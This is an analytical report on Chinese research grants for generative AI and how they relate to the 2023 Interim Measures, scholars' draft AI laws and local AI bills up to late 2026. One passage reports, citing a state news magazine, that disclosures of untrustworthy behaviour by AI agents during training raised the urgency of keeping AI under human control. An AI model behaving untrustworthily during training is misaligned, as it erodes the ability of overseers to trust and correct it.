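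Research on AI also came out of a grant on "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's term for its own model of democracy. Zhang Shuhua, who directs the Institute of Political Science at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhang Xiatian acknowledge the grant, key project 24AZD070, in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管* ("Smart regulation of generative AI", 2025). The grant has the same title as topic no. 74 in the special round. The paper calls it a key project, so the office may have given some bidders in that round a smaller award than it advertised.

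Business scholars could get larger grants for similar questions from the National Natural Science Foundation. In December 2024 the foundation gave Zeng Fu'e of Wuhan University 2 million yuan in direct funding to study how companies can use generative AI to develop new products, according to Wuhan University's *ZENG Fu'e* (2025). The grant is part of a special programme on business administration in the generative AI era, and is at least two and a half times the size of a grant for an NSSFC major project.

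## How the grants relate to the 2023 measures and the AI law debate

China regulates generative AI mainly through rules issued by government departments, and as of late 2026 it still has no general AI law. The main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, came out in July 2023, three months before the fund's first tender list after ChatGPT's release. These dates only partly support the idea that the fund was following the regulators.

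### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, approved the Measures in May 2023 and issued them with the agreement of six other bodies: the state planning agency, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public within China. A company that supplies its model to other firms through a programming interface also counts as a provider. Universities and companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

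Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that the law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred, pornography or harmful false information. They may train models only on data from lawful sources, and need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also label generated images and video, protect users' inputs, and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

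Under a stricter rule, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. The fund's 2024 topics on communication risks and the "public-opinion environment" deal with the same concern.

Under Article 3, the general approach is that supervision should be "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎) and vary by category and grade (分类分级). The Measures don't define the categories or grades. Article 16 leaves that to the departments responsible for each field, so in 2023 the principle largely depended on more detailed rules still to come.

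### From the April draft to the final text

The regulator had published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. The lawyer Cai Peng (2023), of the firm Zhong Lun, set the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. These are some of the main differences:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption stated | Exempt if the public is not offered the service |
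| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
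| Bad output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | No fine of their own, though regulators may suspend the service |

Most of the changes eased the rules for companies. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, argue in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development") that the exemption greatly reduces the burden of compliance while a model is in development. It also reassures firms that want to use generative AI only for their own work. But the final text was stricter in some ways, adding the duty to report illegal content and a power to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Dropping the identity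 clause may have changed little in practice, since the draft had based that requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force.

Part of the explanation may be a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body below its Standing Committee, on 28 April 2023. The meeting called for attention to general-purpose AI, for an environment that favours innovation and for protection against risk. The official question-and-answer sheet on the Measures lists carrying out this instruction as the first reason for issuing them. But the draft had appeared seventeen days before the meeting, so the instruction can't have started the work, though it could have encouraged the regulators to soften the final text.

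### Two drafts by scholars

A government department's rules rank below a statute, and a broader AI law was already on the official agenda. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. Academics then wrote their own drafts, which have no official standing.

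Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discuss two drafts of an AI law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("The AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium in Beihang University's social science journal. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the work on one, the Model AI Law. Its first version came out in August 2023, and its second was available by May 2024. Seven universities, including China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the other, the Scholars' Draft. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) dates its release to March 2024.

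The drafts differ most in how they identify dangerous systems. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains that the Model AI Law uses a "negative list". Anyone who wants to develop or provide a system on the list must first get a licence. Providers of unlisted systems only have to register them, and only once the systems have enough users. People who only research and develop unlisted systems don't have to register. Zhou argues that a list is better than a scale of risk levels because vague levels would leave companies unsure of their obligations.

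The Scholars' Draft instead defines a class of "critical AI" (关键人工智能). According to Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, AI belongs to this class if it is used in critical infrastructure, has a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity, or is a foundation model that reaches a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. Other developers and providers would have lighter obligations, and the law would not apply to scientific research or free open-source AI. A regulator would revise the categories as the technology changed.

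The capability threshold makes the Scholars' Draft better suited to a powerful new model whose uses nobody can yet foresee. The Model AI Law could cover such a model only if the authorities put it on the list in time.

### One law, separate rules or waiting

The contributors to the Beihang symposium disagree about what an AI law should do, but they all favour one of some kind, so the symposium is a poor guide to how much opposition there was to a law.

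Zhou argues for a statute mainly because the existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits whom they can cover and what tools they can use. The Interim Measures, for example, depend on other laws for most penalties. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, adds that companies can't tell how the assessment of large models relates to the separate review of research ethics. A single law could settle this. It could also permit training on copyrighted works under set conditions, which Cheng considers necessary because Chinese developers lack good data.

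Yang Jianjun, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wants the law to centre on safety, with duties to report serious incidents and limits on uses such as detecting people's emotions at work or school. By contrast, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University argue that legal scholars think too much about risk. They want the law to put innovation first, partly because newer systems such as OpenAI's video generator Sora had not produced dangers far beyond what lawmakers had imagined.

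Later reporting counts against that last judgement. *AI立法地方探路* (October 2026), in the state news magazine 瞭望 (Liaowang), reported that recent disclosures of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents during training had made the need for explainable and predictable systems more urgent. It treats keeping AI under human control as a practical problem for legislation.

Several scholars want a general AI law that leaves out much of the detail. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that one statute cannot solve every problem that AI raises. It should turn settled experience into law and leave open questions, such as property rights in data, to later legislation. Separate laws would have to deal with accidents involving self-driving cars and copyright questions raised by generative AI. Dai Xin of Peking University took a similar view in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, published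 in 法治日报 (Legal Daily) in July 2026. Dai wants the law to set out the values that everyone in the industry must consider, who decides what, and by which procedure.

In the same article, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences favors separate rules first and a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argues that China's short, narrow rules have worked, and that AI is used in such different ways that a comprehensive law could end up as a set of vague principles. Court cases and local laws would meanwhile provide experience. This is a serious argument against legislating early, but Zhi's conditions for legislating at all are hard to test. Zhi says lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules work, but gives no way of telling when they understand enough. The same argument could therefore justify waiting indefinitely.

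### Where the law stands in late 2026

The government has so far moved closer to Zhi's position than to either of the scholars' drafts. The State Council's 2024 plan again listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan omitted it and referred only to legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.

AI legislation regained some prominence in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on it, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on the healthy development of AI, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, but the plan set no date for a bill.

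The legislature was more cautious. Its own plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further reading and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. AI appears among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft and the Standing Committee will consider if circumstances allow. None of the ten bills that People's Daily (2026) listed for the committee's August session was about AI.

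In July the technology site IT之家 (2026) ran the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* ("National Development and Reform Commission: will speed up the legislative process for the AI Law"). The article quotes the commission's spokesperson on monitoring risks and softening the effect on jobs but does not mention a law, so it is weak evidence that a bill was near.

Local governments have moved faster. By mid-October, 瞭望 reported, bills in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou's was approaching its third. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had put drafts out for public comment. All of them are titled as laws to promote AI or its industry, but they also contain firm rules:

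- Jiangsu's bill would give people a right to an understandable explanation when an algorithm's decision affects them in fields such as health care, finance or justice.
- Hangzhou's would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals.
- Nanjing's and Hangzhou's would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

The bills also begin to define the grades that the Interim Measures left undefined. They follow Shenzhen and Shanghai, whose 2022 AI laws require advance assessment for high-risk uses and mainly disclosure for the rest. Local laws can't settle everything, though, and the people 瞭望 interviewed still wanted national legislation on liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross provincial borders.

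### Zhang Linghan's key project

Zhang Linghan is the clearest personal link between the fund and the debate over the AI law. Zhang's 2023 grant is a key project rather than a major one. Hebei Finance University's library bulletin lists it as 生成式人工智能的法律定位与分层治理研究 ("the legal status and layered governance of generative AI").

Zhang presents the Scholars' Draft in the Beihang symposium, which credits it to the seven universities without naming individual drafters. By October 2026, when 瞭望 interviewed Zhang about the local bills, Zhang headed an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law and a Beijing laboratory that evaluates AI's ethics and legal compliance.

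The grant's subject also resembles Zhang's proposals for the law, since "layered governance" and a special regime for critical AI both treat some AI systems differently from others. This does not show that the grant produced the proposals, because the fund probably chose Zhang for expertise Zhang already had, and graded regulation was in force in Shenzhen and Shanghai before the project began.

The symposium does not acknowledge Zhang's grant either. It credits a different NSSFC project, 23XFX001, whose number suggests a western project in law from 2023. Yang, the first author, works in Xi'an, in western China, and may well hold that grant. Either way, the fund was paying for scholarship on an AI law when no title on its major-project lists mentioned one.

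### What the major grant on generative AI has produced

The major project on rule-of-law issues in generative AI, 24&ZD135, is more directly connected to the Interim Measures. One of its publications is an article by Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) of the Central University of Finance and Economics, *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, on who should be liable when generative AI produces false information about a person, such as a criminal record they don't have.

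The Measures forbid harm to a person's reputation and make providers responsible to regulators for content, but they don't set out when an injured person can claim compensation, or from whom. Zhu finds the general law also unclear on this. Courts have not settled which interests to protect or whether the victim must prove fault, and victims struggle to show what caused the false output.

Zhu's solution is to base liability on fault. If the defendant handled personal information, the court should presume fault, so the defendant has to disprove it. In other cases, the victim has to prove fault. To decide whether someone is liable, courts should combine the standard elements of a wrong under Article 1165 of the Civil Code with the weighing of interests under Article 998.

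Zhu's most unusual proposal is for cases where nobody can tell whose conduct produced the false information. It borrows from Article 1254, which makes the occupants of a building compensate someone harmed by a thrown or dropped object if any of them might have done it and nobody can identify the culprit. Similarly, the provider and the users who may have caused the false output would share the cost. This would help victims, who seldom have access to the technical evidence, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme because some of those who pay may have done nothing wrong.

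Zhu takes the aims of these rules from the regulators. He seeks to balance the "healthy development and standardised application" of generative AI with the protection of citizens' lawful rights, and both phrases closely follow Article 1 of the Measures. In this case, regulation clearly shaped funded research. Zhu advises courts on how to apply the Civil Code to a problem the Measures leave open, but does not try to rewrite the Measures. Judges could adopt much of this advice without new legislation.

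The paper by Chen Zhuo and Chen Yunsong that acknowledges the other major grant, 24&ZD168, has less to do with regulation because it is about the social effects of humanlike AI.

### Did the grants follow regulation?

| Date | Regulation and law | Research funding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Draft measures (11 April); Politburo meeting (28 April) | Guide to annual-project topics |
| June–August 2023 | AI law on the State Council's plan; Interim Measures issued and in force; first Model AI Law | |
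| 2023 round of annual projects | | Nine grants name generative AI, including Zhang's |
| 20 October 2023 | | Major-project list without generative AI |
| 28 December 2023 | | Winners of the 2023 major projects announced |
| March 2024 | Scholars' Draft | |
| 12 April 2024 | | Major-project list with generative AI and large models |
| 12 December 2024 | | Winners of the 2024 major projects announced |
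| March 2026 | Justice minister promises faster research on AI legislation | Zhu's article |

Generative AI was not on the October 2023 list, where it should have been if the fund had simply followed the regulators. It appeared one round later, and the two topics on law and communication risks used the regulators' term. This timing is compatible with a delayed response to the Measures, but two lists are too few to establish one.

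The slow process for choosing major-project topics explains the delay fairly well, but not fully. Scholars were already winning annual projects on generative AI that year, while the major-project list takes longer to prepare and may have omitted the subject for that reason. However, the National Office could have added generative AI late, as it did with Xi Jinping Thought on Culture, and did not.

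Regulators and the fund may also have been responding to the same political signals. The Politburo asked for both innovation and protection against risk, and the 2024 topics divide similarly, with large models mostly linked to industry and generative AI to law and harm. This similarity is weak evidence, since Chinese policy documents pair development with security on almost every subject. Later events are stronger evidence, because the fund and the legislature both openly followed the Party's Fourth Plenum of October 2025. The fund's topic on a legal system for AI governance came from a special tender on the plenum, and the legislature's 2026 plan says that its work implements the plenum's decisions.

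ChatGPT's success would have given regulators, scholars and the fund a reason to turn to generative AI even without any instruction from above. Most likely, both the technology and the Party's interest in it drew their attention to the subject, and the major projects took it up late because their topics usually take longer to choose.

There is much less evidence that the grants influenced regulation. The major projects can't have affected the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, more than four months before the fund announced the winners of its 2023 round on 28 December. China has no national AI law that they could have shaped, and 瞭望 traces the local bills to existing national rules and local experience. Scholars such as Zhang do contribute to the debate, but they could have done so without the fund's money.
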